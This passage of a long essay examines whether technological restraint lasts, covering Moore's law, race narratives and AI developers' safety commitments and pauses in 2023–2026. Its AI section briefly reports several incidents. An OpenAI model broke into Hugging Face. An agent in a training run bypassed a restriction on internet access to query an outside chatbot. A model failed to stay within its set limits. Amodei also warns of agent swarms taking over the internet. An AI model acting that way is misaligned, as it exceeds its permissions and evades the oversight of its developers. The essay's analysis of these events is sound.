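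When one funder holds back, others may replace only part of the money. Herzog and Parson describe how American restrictions on federal funding for human embryo research left state and private funders free to continue. Private money went mainly to work with a foreseeable medical or commercial use, so early-stage science suffered most. A funder who holds back may therefore have more effect on research that is far from a product than on work that investors already want to finance.

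### Does restraint last longer if it starts early?

One answer to Collingridge's dilemma is to begin restraint before anyone has invested heavily in a technology. Several of the cases seem to support this. Scientists discouraged geoengineering for decades when nobody had invested in it, and the taboo against it has weakened as people have begun to fund it. Geneticists observed their moratorium before the biotechnology industry existed, and some broke the later rules once companies were competing to make insulin.

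Other cases fit the question of voluntary restraint badly. The United States spent 26 years and a great deal of money on biological weapons before it gave them up. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023, decades after building them. Herzog and Parson also discuss the moratorium on commercial whaling, which governments agreed to in 1982, when the industry was centuries old. Governments made these decisions and could enforce them on companies that had already invested.

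Heritable genome editing is a different kind of exception. Scientists agreed to hold back before an industry existed, but He Jiankui broke the agreement within three years. Starting early did not stop him because he needed little money and was seeking fame more than profit. Amazon began its moratorium on police use of its facial recognition after investing heavily in the technology, yet the moratorium has lasted for years because police customers mattered little to its business.

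Herzog and Parson expect early moratoria to be less stable in moral conflicts over a new technology, because scientific progress can change what the activity is and why people object to it. Public arguments about embryo research changed when scientists found ways to obtain similar cells without embryos. The boundary around mirror life could shift similarly as chemists find useful products that require building more and more of a mirror cell.

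Expected profit explains the cases better than past spending does. A company may abandon a factory that cost billions if it no longer expects to profit from it, and a start-up may fight hard for a product it has spent very little on so far. On this view, restraint is most likely to last if it begins before anyone can expect to earn much from ignoring it. This is usually, but not always, before large investments are made.

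Even this pattern may be misleading, because young technologies often don't work yet. A moratorium on mirror bacteria cannot fail while nobody can make them, so its first few years will look like a success whether or not anyone is holding back. Investors also avoid technologies that are illegal, impractical or unlikely to find buyers, so restraint can appear to last even when it has little effect.

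Technologies also differ in how much failure people can tolerate. Korzekwa points out that most past technologies became more dangerous as people built more of them, so preventing nine out of ten nuclear power stations would have prevented most of the risk. He worries that a single powerful AI system could endanger the whole world. A single self-replicating mirror bacterium might do the same. For technologies like these, even genome editing's record of one known breach in more than ten years would not be good enough.

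Solar geoengineering may soon provide a better test of whether restraint can survive commercial pressure than any of the completed cases. The equipment is within reach, some investors now expect to profit, and most countries have no specific law against it. If governments keep refusing it for another decade while companies compete to sell it to them, that would be much stronger evidence than the decades when nobody was trying to sell it.

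## How stories of progress sustain institutions and investment

In the historical cases, restraint seemed to last while nobody expected to earn much by ignoring it. But directors and investors can't observe the profits of a technology that doesn't exist yet, so they have to judge them from forecasts, business plans and what other people seem to believe. Scholars in the sociology of expectations study how such beliefs arise and what people do because of them.

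In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) point out that expectations are especially important before a product reaches the market, when backers must keep funding it although nobody can yet show that it is useful. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) treats expectations as part of how technologies come about, because they attract money and guide what people prepare for.

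### From promise to deadline

The Dutch scholar Harro van Lente argued in *Promising technology* (1993) that people turn promises about technology into requirements. He and his colleague Arie Rip later described this as a repeating cycle. For the DNA printer, one cycle might run as follows.

1. A scientist tells a venture fund that within five years a benchtop machine could print a whole gene in an afternoon. The fund finds this persuasive because slow gene synthesis is a problem it already knows about, and because the scientist has succeeded before.
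2. The fund invests $20 million. The scientist can now hire engineers and work for a few years without selling anything.
3. The fund's contract names a strand length, an error rate and a date. If the company misses them, it gets no more money, so what began as a possibility is now an obligation.
4. Rivals read about the investment. They don't know whether the company will succeed, but they are afraid of being late, so they promise their own investors a printer by the same date.
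5. One of them sells a printer in the sixth year. People remember the forecast as roughly correct, conclude that the printer was bound to arrive about then, and take the scientist's next forecast more seriously.

After the last step, people see a forecast that came true. They rarely remember similar forecasts that failed, and they cannot know how long the printer would have taken if nobody had promised it.

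A fund can also use the contract to exercise restraint. If the contract requires the company to screen orders as well as meet targets for strand length and error rate, safety becomes part of what the company must deliver. The fund gives up much less this way than by refusing to invest, and it redirects the work of people who are about to start anyway.

In *Imagined Futures* (2016), the German sociologist Jens Beckert explains why investors act on promises about new technology. They cannot calculate the odds for something that has never existed, so they act as though a described future were real. Beckert calls these beliefs "fictional expectations". Companies produce them with strategic plans, technological projections, business plans and other tools that Beckert (2021) calls "instruments of imagination".

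Beckert argues that forecasts matter because they set off economic activity, whether or not the future they describe arrives. He does not claim that they tend to fulfil themselves. A company can therefore use a forecast to raise money, hire the best engineers and frighten its rivals into a race, even if the forecast turns out to be wrong.

Fear of losing a technology race can move a great deal of public and private money, as it did with high-definition television, one of van Lente's cases. Japanese engineers developed an analogue system, and in 1986 European governments and companies began a rival analogue programme so that Japan would not set the world standard. American engineers then showed that a digital system was practical. Europe abandoned its programme in 1993, and viewers eventually bought a different technology from the one it had funded.

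### Moore's law

The best-known forecast of this kind is from 1965, when Gordon Moore, head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for ten years, reaching 65,000 by 1975. He based the prediction on cost. Putting more components on a chip lowers the cost of each one, until so many chips have defects that the cost rises again. The number of components that gives the lowest cost per component grows as manufacturing improves, and Moore extended that trend from five data points. According to the Computer History Museum's *Moore's Law@50*, Moore's article began as an internal document meant to encourage customers to use the most advanced chips.

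In 1975 Moore changed his forecast to a doubling about every two years. Mollick (2006) describes Moore's law as several different predictions that replaced one another as the industry changed. He also found that Moore had left chips from 1965 to 1968 out of his graph because none came close to the most complex design that manufacturers could have made. Robert Noyce, who founded Intel with Moore, reprinted the graph for a wider public in 1977 and labelled it as though it covered chips in general. Readers therefore saw almost twenty years of unbroken growth, which looked more like a law of nature than the full data would have.

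Moore's Law became useful because no company can make a new generation of chips alone. The economist Kenneth Flamm, in *Measuring Moore's Law*, describes how innovation in chip manufacturing was coordinated across many branches of engineering. Suppose a new chip needs a better lens and a better light-sensitive coating from different suppliers. Each supplier can finish in three years, or in two if it spends an extra $10 million. If the chip arrives a year sooner, each earns an extra $15 million. If both hurry, each nets $5 million, but a supplier that hurries alone loses $10 million because the chip still has to wait for the other part.

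With these numbers, a supplier should hurry only if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that the other will. There are two equilibria, one where both hurry and one where both take three years, and a date that everyone believes can settle which one they reach. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, the historian Cyrus Mody describes Moore's law as playing this role. Companies, universities and government agencies could not see everything the others were doing, but the law gave them a target. Mody adds that even chief executives felt unable to change the pace, because each believed that collaborators and competitors were committed to it.

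The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued more generally in *Knowing Machines* (1996) that a persistent technological trend is an institution, which lasts because people believe it will last and gain a stake in continuing it. On this view, engineers who work nights to keep up with the trend produce the regularity that outsiders attribute to technology itself.

From the early 1990s, the American industry wrote the expectation into roadmaps, which listed what each part of the manufacturing process had to achieve and by when. International roadmaps followed at the end of the decade. Christophe Lécuyer, in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), says that Moore and his closest associates established both the American and the international roadmaps because Intel depended on other companies to develop materials and equipment in time. In his account, skilful management of the roadmaps helped Intel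 dominate the industry until the mid-2010s. A company that sets a shared schedule can choose dates that suit its own factories.

### How much was belief?

Moore doubted that his 1975 forecast had much effect at the time, telling Mollick that he didn't think "anybody was planning their business around it". If he was right, belief in the law cannot explain the rapid growth of the 1960s and early 1970s. Lécuyer, by contrast, describes the law as a tool that Moore designed from the beginning to drive innovation, sell chips and beat competitors. The two accounts are compatible if Moore promoted the law early but the rest of the industry took years to organise itself around it.

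Mollick thinks foreign competition did more to set the pace. Around 1980, most American companies tried to make a new generation of memory chips, which held 64 kilobits each, with techniques intended for the following generation, and ran into delays. Earlier, such delays would have postponed the whole generation, because the few companies that finished on time could not have supplied the market. But Japanese companies had caught up with the help of a government research programme. They improved their existing designs instead, and reached the market almost two years before most of their American rivals. By 1983 they controlled three quarters of world sales of this type of memory.

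Being late hurt these companies whether or not they believed in Moore's law. Prices fell quickly once production began, so latecomers had high costs and had to sell at low prices. That penalty also limits what a slower roadmap could have achieved. In the example of the lens and the coating, both suppliers would keep to a three-year schedule because neither gains by finishing early. But when two companies sell the same memory chip, each gains by being first, so one of them would probably have broken a slower schedule unless something else held it back.

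Demand for chips mattered too. *Measuring Moore's Law* estimates that the cost of making a transistor fell 20% to 30% a year, and customers kept finding uses for cheaper chips. Without those customers, chipmakers could not have paid for the next factory, regardless of the forecast.

Belief also failed to overcome physical obstacles. In 1975 Moore expected a new kind of memory, the charge-coupled device, to reach the market within a few years, and others in the industry shared his confidence. The devices turned out to be too sensitive to natural background radiation. The roadmaps had projected much higher processor speeds, but speeds levelled off in the mid-2000s because faster chips overheated. Intel later reached volume production of its 10-nanometre chips about three years behind its original plan.

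The writer Kevin Kelly holds that the Moore's Law trend comes from the materials and that people can do little to speed it up or slow it down. IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* argues that nothing about it was inevitable. The evidence fits a position between these two. Physics and demand made rapid improvement possible and worth paying for, and shared belief in the trend helped thousands of organisations make the same improvement at the same time. According to Flamm, a new generation of manufacturing equipment arrived roughly every three years from the 1970s to the mid-1990s. After the roadmaps began, the interval shortened to about two years, which suggests that physics had left some room for choice. But the personal computer market was booming in those years, so the roadmaps may deserve only part of the credit.

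### Belief in progress before the Industrial Revolution

Moore's law was a narrow forecast with dates and numbers, but some historians argue that modern economic growth itself depends on a general belief in progress. In *A Culture of Growth* (2016), the economic historian Joel Mokyr argues that seventeenth-century thinkers such as Francis Bacon spread the idea that knowledge of nature could improve human life. Scholars across Europe exchanged discoveries and judged one another's work, and Britain had the skilled craftsmen to apply the results.

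Competition is also part of Mokyr's explanation. Europe was divided into many states, so a ruler who suppressed new ideas risked losing talented people to a neighbour. This resembles the futility argument, except that the restraint was censorship and most people are now glad it failed.

*Enlightenment Ideals and Belief in Progress* (Almelhem, Iyigun and colleagues, 2026) tests part of Mokyr's theory on 264,443 works printed in England between 1500 and 1900. A 2024 draft by Almelhem and colleagues describes the method. A program sorted words into 60 topics, grouping those that tend to appear in the same volumes. The researchers used these topics to estimate how much each volume drew on the language of science, religion or political economy. They also gave each volume a progress score, based on words that dictionaries and thesauruses associate with progress, and an industrial score, based on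 terms from the indexes of a Victorian handbook of machinery.

From the eighteenth century, volumes with more industrial language were also more progress-oriented, especially if they combined the language of science with that of political economy. In the draft, works written in purely scientific language were largely neutral about progress. Almelhem and colleagues take the pattern as support for Mokyr, because it suggests that the idea of progress reached people close to industry as well as famous philosophers.

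Alternatively, writers may have used the language of progress when they needed to persuade people outside science. A chemist writing for other chemists had no reason to promise a better world, but an engineer who wanted support for a canal did. If so, this language was an early form of the promise that van Lente describes.

The dates are also uncertain. The draft, which used 173,031 works, placed the rise in progress-oriented industrial writing in the seventeenth century, but the published article places it in the eighteenth. The later date is close to the start of industrialisation, so some writers may have praised progress because they could already see it. The program also did not account for word order, which makes it hard to distinguish a promise of improvement from a complaint that none had come. Almelhem and colleagues acknowledge that new discoveries, the growth of higher education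 and changes in who wrote in English could have produced similar patterns. Their claim that belief helped cause industrialisation relies more on Mokyr's history than on their own counts.

### Telling dependence from repetition

Christopher Lasch, an American historian, asked in *The True and Only Heaven* (1991) why people still believed in progress after the wars and massacres of the twentieth century. He concluded that the modern idea of progress promises steadily rising consumption instead of a perfect society, so no catastrophe refutes it as long as people keep getting richer. Lasch thought people could do without this belief. He distinguished optimism, which expects things to improve, from hope, which does not depend on that expectation, and he described communities of farmers and craftsmen who had worked hard while accepting limits.

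The Consilience Project, a group that publishes essays on global risks, argues in *Development in Progress* (2024) that the usual story of progress includes what a technology was meant to achieve but leaves out much of the damage to other people, nature and later generations. Decision-makers who believe that story will approve technologies they would reject if they also considered the damage. The essay recommends looking for such side effects before a technology spreads.

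Lasch and the Consilience Project both assume that stories of progress do much to sustain institutions and investment, but an institution may repeat a story without depending on it. A company that promises to transform medicine might build the same machine if it could talk only about profit. To detect dependence, researchers would need to find cases where the story changed but the underlying business did not, and then check whether funding or staffing changed.

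In *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (2001), Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau studied 95 companies that changed their names to internet-related ones during the dot-com boom, in 1998 and 1999. Over the ten days around the announcement, the companies' shares gained about 74% more than expected. The gain was similar whether or not the company did much business on the internet. Cooper and colleagues later found that, after the crash, companies gained value by removing internet references from their names.

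These were mostly small companies in a speculative boom, and a company raises new money from a higher share price only if it sells shares. But the result shows that investors can respond to a story almost independently of what a company does. They can also abandon a story quickly, since the name that attracted them in 1999 put them off two years later.

The chip industry ended its international roadmap in 2016, after improvement had slowed and most manufacturers had stopped competing to make the most advanced chips. A successor roadmap with a wider scope replaced it, but the promise of regular doubling of transistor counts had lost much of its authority. World chip sales still nearly doubled over the next eight years. Chip companies seem to have needed the shared schedule to coordinate a particular kind of progress, but not to attract customers or capital.

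Studies of public language can show which companies used a phrase, when they began to use it, and whether it appeared before or after an investment, but they can rarely establish that investors would have decided differently without it. Board minutes, loan conditions and staff budgets are better evidence, because a forecast that sets a repayment date constrains a company more than the same forecast in a speech.

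### Stories of a race

A story that a technology is inevitable puts pressure on a developer even if no particular rival is building it, and a story about a race adds a rival who will get there first. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh distinguished the dangers of talking about an AI race from the dangers of having one. Talk alone can make governments treat each other as enemies, discourage them from sharing safety research and make careful deliberation look like weakness. It can also start a race, because a government that hears its rival is racing has a reason to race too.

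The "missile gap" is a precedent. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the issue in 1960. Satellite photographs soon showed that the Soviets had only a handful and that the United States was ahead, but it still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The false belief was only part of the reason, because the air force had wanted even more missiles and had some support in Congress. As with the atomic bomb after Germany's surrender, the programme had gained other supporters by the time its original justification disappeared.

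Several recent works examine stories about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that can do most intellectual work people do. ÓhÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) argued that there was little evidence of a Chinese national effort to win a race to superintelligence, and that American claims of such an effort could help create one. *Artificial Power* (2025), by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, argued that the promise of AGI helps companies justify enormous investments and dismiss questions about present harms. *Stop Treating "AGI" as the North-Star Goal of AI Research* (2025), by Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, objected that the term creates an illusion that researchers agree on a goal. These works rely mainly on arguments supported by quotations and examples, which are stronger evidence that the stories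 are common than of what effects they have.

The writer Ruxandra Teslo, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, sees "a feeling of inevitability and helplessness" among people who create AI. She said some want an outside force to stop them because they feel they cannot stop themselves. This is one observer's impression, but it matches Mody's description of chip executives who kept up a pace that they felt bound by. It also suggests that a regulator might meet less resistance inside companies than the companies' public statements imply.

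The same newsletter quotes an OpenAI employee known as roon, who claims that being convinced of AGI has been the best predictor of an organisation's success in recent decades. He adds that such organisations end up working to bring AGI about faster, whatever their original goal. If investors and recruits reward this belief, sceptical companies will shrink even if nobody persuades them. But people forget the companies that believed and failed. AI has also advanced very quickly, so some believers may have succeeded because they predicted its progress correctly, without having caused it.

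### Expecting others to hold back

Companies can start a race because they expect rivals to build a technology, so expecting rivals to hold back can sometimes prevent one. Suppose two DNA companies each earn $10 million a year if neither sells a printer and $6 million if both do. If only one sells a printer, it earns only $8 million, because insurers and journalists single it out, and the other earns $3 million. Each company therefore earns more by holding back if it expects the other to do the same.

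A company that holds back can expect $10 million if its rival also holds back and $3 million if the rival builds. A company that builds can expect $8 million if its rival holds back and $6 million if the rival also builds. Building therefore has the higher expected payoff when the chance that the rival builds is above 40%. Directors who put that chance at 30% should shelve the printer, and directors who put it at 50% should build. A few confident articles about the inevitable arrival of DNA printers could raise directors' estimates enough to change their decision, and a credible public promise by the rival to hold back could reverse it.

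Whether stories can have this effect depends on the payments. If a company that sold the only printer earned $12 million instead of $8 million, building would be more profitable whatever the directors believed about the rival. A story of shared restraint would then help only if it changed what the directors wanted or what customers would buy.

Expectations of restraint influenced the search for substitutes for chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that damage the ozone layer. DuPont, the largest producer, began looking for substitutes in the 1970s. It cut back the research around 1981, when American regulation had come to seem unlikely, and resumed it in 1986 as governments moved towards an international limit. Substitutes cost more to make, so DuPont could expect to sell them only if its competitors also had to give up the cheaper product. Every producer could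 infer from the expected limit what to develop and by when.

DuPont was responding to the prospect of legal restrictions, which are more credible than a rival's good intentions. It also had the laboratories to profit from a switch.

Expectations can hold companies back even when nobody wants restraint. *Dual dynamics of promises and waiting games*, a study of nanotechnology that Rip co-wrote, looked at large flexible electronics and new ways of delivering drugs. Researchers and policymakers had promised so much, in such general terms, that companies could not tell what customers would actually want. They were reluctant to invest in specific products, and development stalled while they waited. A grand story of progress can therefore raise public money for a field while discouraging the private investment needed to turn it into products.

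Stories of restraint are harder to sustain than stories of a race, because companies announce the printers they launch but usually tell nobody when they decide against one. Directors who follow the news hear about the rivals that build and almost none of those that hold back, so they tend to overestimate the chance that their own rivals are about to build. A company that wants its rivals to hold back too therefore has a reason to announce its own restraint.

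## What AI developers promised and did, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, AI developers have been promising to restrain themselves while competing hard for capital, customers and staff. Their record has no control group, because the leading companies all faced the same incidents and sold to many of the same customers, and nobody can observe what any of them would have done without its promises. Much of the evidence also comes from the companies themselves.

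### The promises of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. No leading developer paused. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. Dario Amodei, who runs the OpenAI competitor Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones.

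In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more joined later. They promised to have outsiders help test models before release, find ways to mark AI-generated content, and protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights has the whole model. None of the commitments required a company to slow its AI development.

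Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on what they had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. For protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company that protects its weights well but publishes nothing about it would also score zero, so the low scores may partly reflect secrecy.

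Promises that include a number are easier to check. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would give a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to that, and OpenAI disbanded the team the same month. Wang and Soni (2026) report in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* that safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's research computing in a sample week in July 2026, though this figure is not strictly comparable with the fifth OpenAI promised.

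Anthropic came closest to promising a pause. In September 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into levels of danger and required stronger safeguards at each level. Under the policy, if the safeguards fell behind, Anthropic would stop training more powerful models until they caught up. Other leading developers published similar policies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that each company would set for itself.

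Anthropic had also promised that by the time it reached level 3, it would define level 4, including tests to warn that a model was approaching that level. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company released its first level 3 model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025 without publishing those tests. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that its current one specified which capabilities would put a model in level 4. Anthropic did give Opus 4 the level 3 protections it had promised, but it dropped part of its commitment to prepare for level 4.

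*Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) defends commitments that companies can revise. Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic and is married to its president, compares them to the rough first version of a product. Rigorous standards could take decades to develop, so he would rather have companies try something imperfect and improve it. He suggests that critics look at how often a company revises its policy and whether it settles the questions it left open. But a company under competitive pressure will be much more tempted to loosen its commitments than to tighten them.

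### Permission to relax if rivals do

Several companies have safety policies that depend partly on what their rivals do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind warns in its framework that it may follow its own protocols only if others adopt similar ones.

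In the mathematical models, conditional restraint works because players respond to a rival's caution as well as to its racing. These clauses let a company relax when a competitor relaxes, but don't require it to be more careful when a competitor is. The company that would gain from relaxing also decides whether the condition has been met.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 24 February 2026, no longer commits the company to pause whenever its safeguards are inadequate. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Amodei has since said that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). If so, even strict compliance with the new policy would seldom require a delay of more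 than a few months.

The new policy also depends more on Anthropic's judgement of its own risks. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the company's February risk report and found in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models, and METR thought the sample too small and the questions too coarse. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research.

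### Products held back

Developers have been more willing to delay finished products than to delay research. Anthropic had a version of Claude ready in the summer of 2022 but did not release it, partly because it feared starting a race. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT that November started such a race.

In early 2025, days before the planned launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's safety staff warned that the model might give dangerously detailed instructions for making biological weapons. Amodei told them to take as long as they needed to find out, according to Realtid's *Lämnade OpenAI*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. They judged the model less dangerous than they had feared, and Anthropic released it.

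In 2026, Anthropic delayed Mythos for much longer because it considered the model too dangerous to release publicly, given what it could do in cyberattacks. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the software engineer's blog Tech Trenches, which is very critical of the company, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June. He thought it had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. Meta released a new model, Muse Spark, during the delay. An unauthorised group also gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

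If Amodei is right about the lead, the delay was a real commercial sacrifice. But a developer can still use a model it withholds from customers. Anthropic's researchers work with models that nobody outside the company can buy, so such a delay can protect the public from misuse while barely slowing research towards the next model.

### OpenAI's pauses

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists this among several incidents that year in which models attacked real organisations, in some cases during tests of their hacking skills. Google, Meta and Anthropic each disclosed at least one such incident.

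In August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some training for two weeks, as Kahn (2026) noted in Fortune. It had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, on the models it was preparing for release. It kept its largest planned such run on hold until 28 August. Outside investigators studied the attack on Hugging Face, but the dates and extent of the pause come from OpenAI.

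While that run was on hold, Meta released Muse Glimmer and xAI, by then part of SpaceX, released Grok 4.6. Both companies must have started work on these models long before OpenAI stopped, so the releases are not evidence of replacement. On 3 September OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model so far.

Later that month, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs bypassed a restriction on internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run. By 25 September, it had also announced a pause on all other training and testing of its most capable models, and on running them with software tools, until it had added safeguards.

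On 28 September news emerged that OpenAI had halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU attributes the decision to concerns among OpenAI's researchers. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits set for it. OpenAI gave up more by abandoning this release than by the August pause, since it had a finished product and an October launch planned. But it had released the previous version less than four weeks earlier, so it still had a recent model to sell.

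Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September with restricted access. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, in the newsletter thezvi, judged that Anthropic then had the best model available, at least until OpenAI released its next models. OpenAI may therefore have lost customers because of its restraint. Nobody has measured how many, and some of them might have preferred Opus 5.5 to GPT-6.1 Astra anyway.

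### Amodei's September essay

Anthropic also interrupted some of its training that summer. It reported on 31 August that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and had paused reinforcement learning in its riskier training environments for several weeks. It continued other work and released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September, Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. His reasons were that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown that a swarm of AI agents could pursue a goal in ways nobody had asked for. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

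Amodei proposed three steps. Each developer would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on limits on the pace of development, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first. Amodei said companies would need government support for some of the second step because competition law could be an obstacle.

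The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, the new name of Musk's company, supported the call. President Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, opposed it. OpenAI also quickly followed a rival's example by promising to admit evaluators, but this doesn't require a company to slow down. thezvi praised both companies' promises but later wrote that they had not given evaluators the full access they had described, partly to protect trade secrets.

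Critics noticed that Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay. The release broke no promise, since Amodei had written that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. Anthropic must also have trained the model before he published. Still, the release shows that his call for pacing changed little in the short run. Anthropic told prospective investors that it saw frequent releases as part of staying at the frontier.

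### Six weeks and fourteen days

On 30 November Anthropic went further and announced several steps it would take without waiting for its rivals (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from very large amounts of text and other data. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic would use the time to protect its weights better and to improve alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. It would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

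Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. The transfers are a small share of the company's roughly 5,300 employees at the end of September, but they take experienced people away from the teams that determine how quickly it develops models.

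Anthropic also introduced a trial rule. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait from every frontier developer.

Most of the business continued as before. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, although it was holding back the general release of some newer models until it could detect misuse better. On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI published a statement saying it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. According to Tech Trenches, the statement included no threshold, timetable or enforcing body. The delay runs until at least January, so it is too early to say what rivals will release during it.

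Tech Trenches objects that no outsider can confirm the delay, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training begins. The 14-day rule is also hard to verify, because much research could count as either safety or capability work, and Anthropic decides which. Embedded evaluators could check both promises if Anthropic let them inspect its training schedule and computing records, but it has not said that anyone has this access.

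### What investors and customers push for

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, so it had to describe these pressures to investors in a prospectus, where false statements carry legal penalties. Wang and Soni reviewed a draft in September and found that Anthropic called the returns on its safety spending unclear. The company also said that new models drive customers' usage and therefore its revenue, and that staying at the frontier inherently involved a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases.

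Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on 26 October, before pricing its shares. The company warned that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to Boston 25 News (*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). It also warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue, according to Tech Trenches. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that the company was asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

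Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, so these warnings don't show that Anthropic expected to lose much by being careful. Its contracts are better evidence of pressure. thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic must pay around $450 billion for computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under agreements it cannot cancel. That averages roughly $45 billion to $64 billion a year. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year at that rate. If revenue stopped growing, computing bills could take most of it, so Anthropic cannot go long without growth.

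Anthropic can afford to wait six weeks. It had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, before the share sale raised over $100 billion more. Its other shareholders also have little power to stop it. The founders hold a special share that gives them 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so unhappy investors can sell their shares but cannot outvote the founders. At BP, by contrast, a fund could buy a stake and press the managers to change course.

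Pressure from customers may be stronger. Growth slowed to 45% over the three months of the third quarter, which thezvi attributes partly to rivals having better models for a time. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes one technology executive who called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". A developer that falls behind can therefore lose sales within months. Anthropic had recently regained a strong position when it announced its delay, so it stood to lose less by waiting.

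Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow product releases or limit what Anthropic earns from its best models. On this view, investors would treat restraint as a cost, but judging by the share price, they soon seemed to do the opposite.

### The share price on 30 November

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, closing at $106.45. That added about $260 billion to the company's value, based on the number of shares implied by its valuation when it went public. Several things other than investors rewarding a developer for holding back could explain the rise.

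| Date in 2026 | Event | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November | First day of trading, after an offer price of $83 | $97.17 at the close |
| 25 November | Lowest price since the offering | $73.85 |
| 27 November | Last trading day before the essay | $91.88 at the close |
| 30 November | Essay published, shares due to join MSCI indexes | $106.45 at the close |
| 3 December | Nasdaq announces that the shares will join the NASDAQ 100 | $121.04 at the close |

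Investors probably knew about the delay before the essay appeared. According to Tech Trenches, the October prospectus disclosed that Anthropic had "recently" decided to put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month". This account comes from a critic, but it quotes the filing's exact words and places them among the risk factors. If it is accurate, investors had known about the delay for five weeks, and the essay added only details such as the January date and the 14-day rule.

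An index change also fell on the same day. Index funds hold the shares in a published list, so they must buy a company's shares when it joins. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* reports that MSCI, which publishes several of the most widely followed lists, said it would add Anthropic at the close of trading on 30 November. MSCI (2026) gives the same date for all that month's changes, but its summary does not mention Anthropic.

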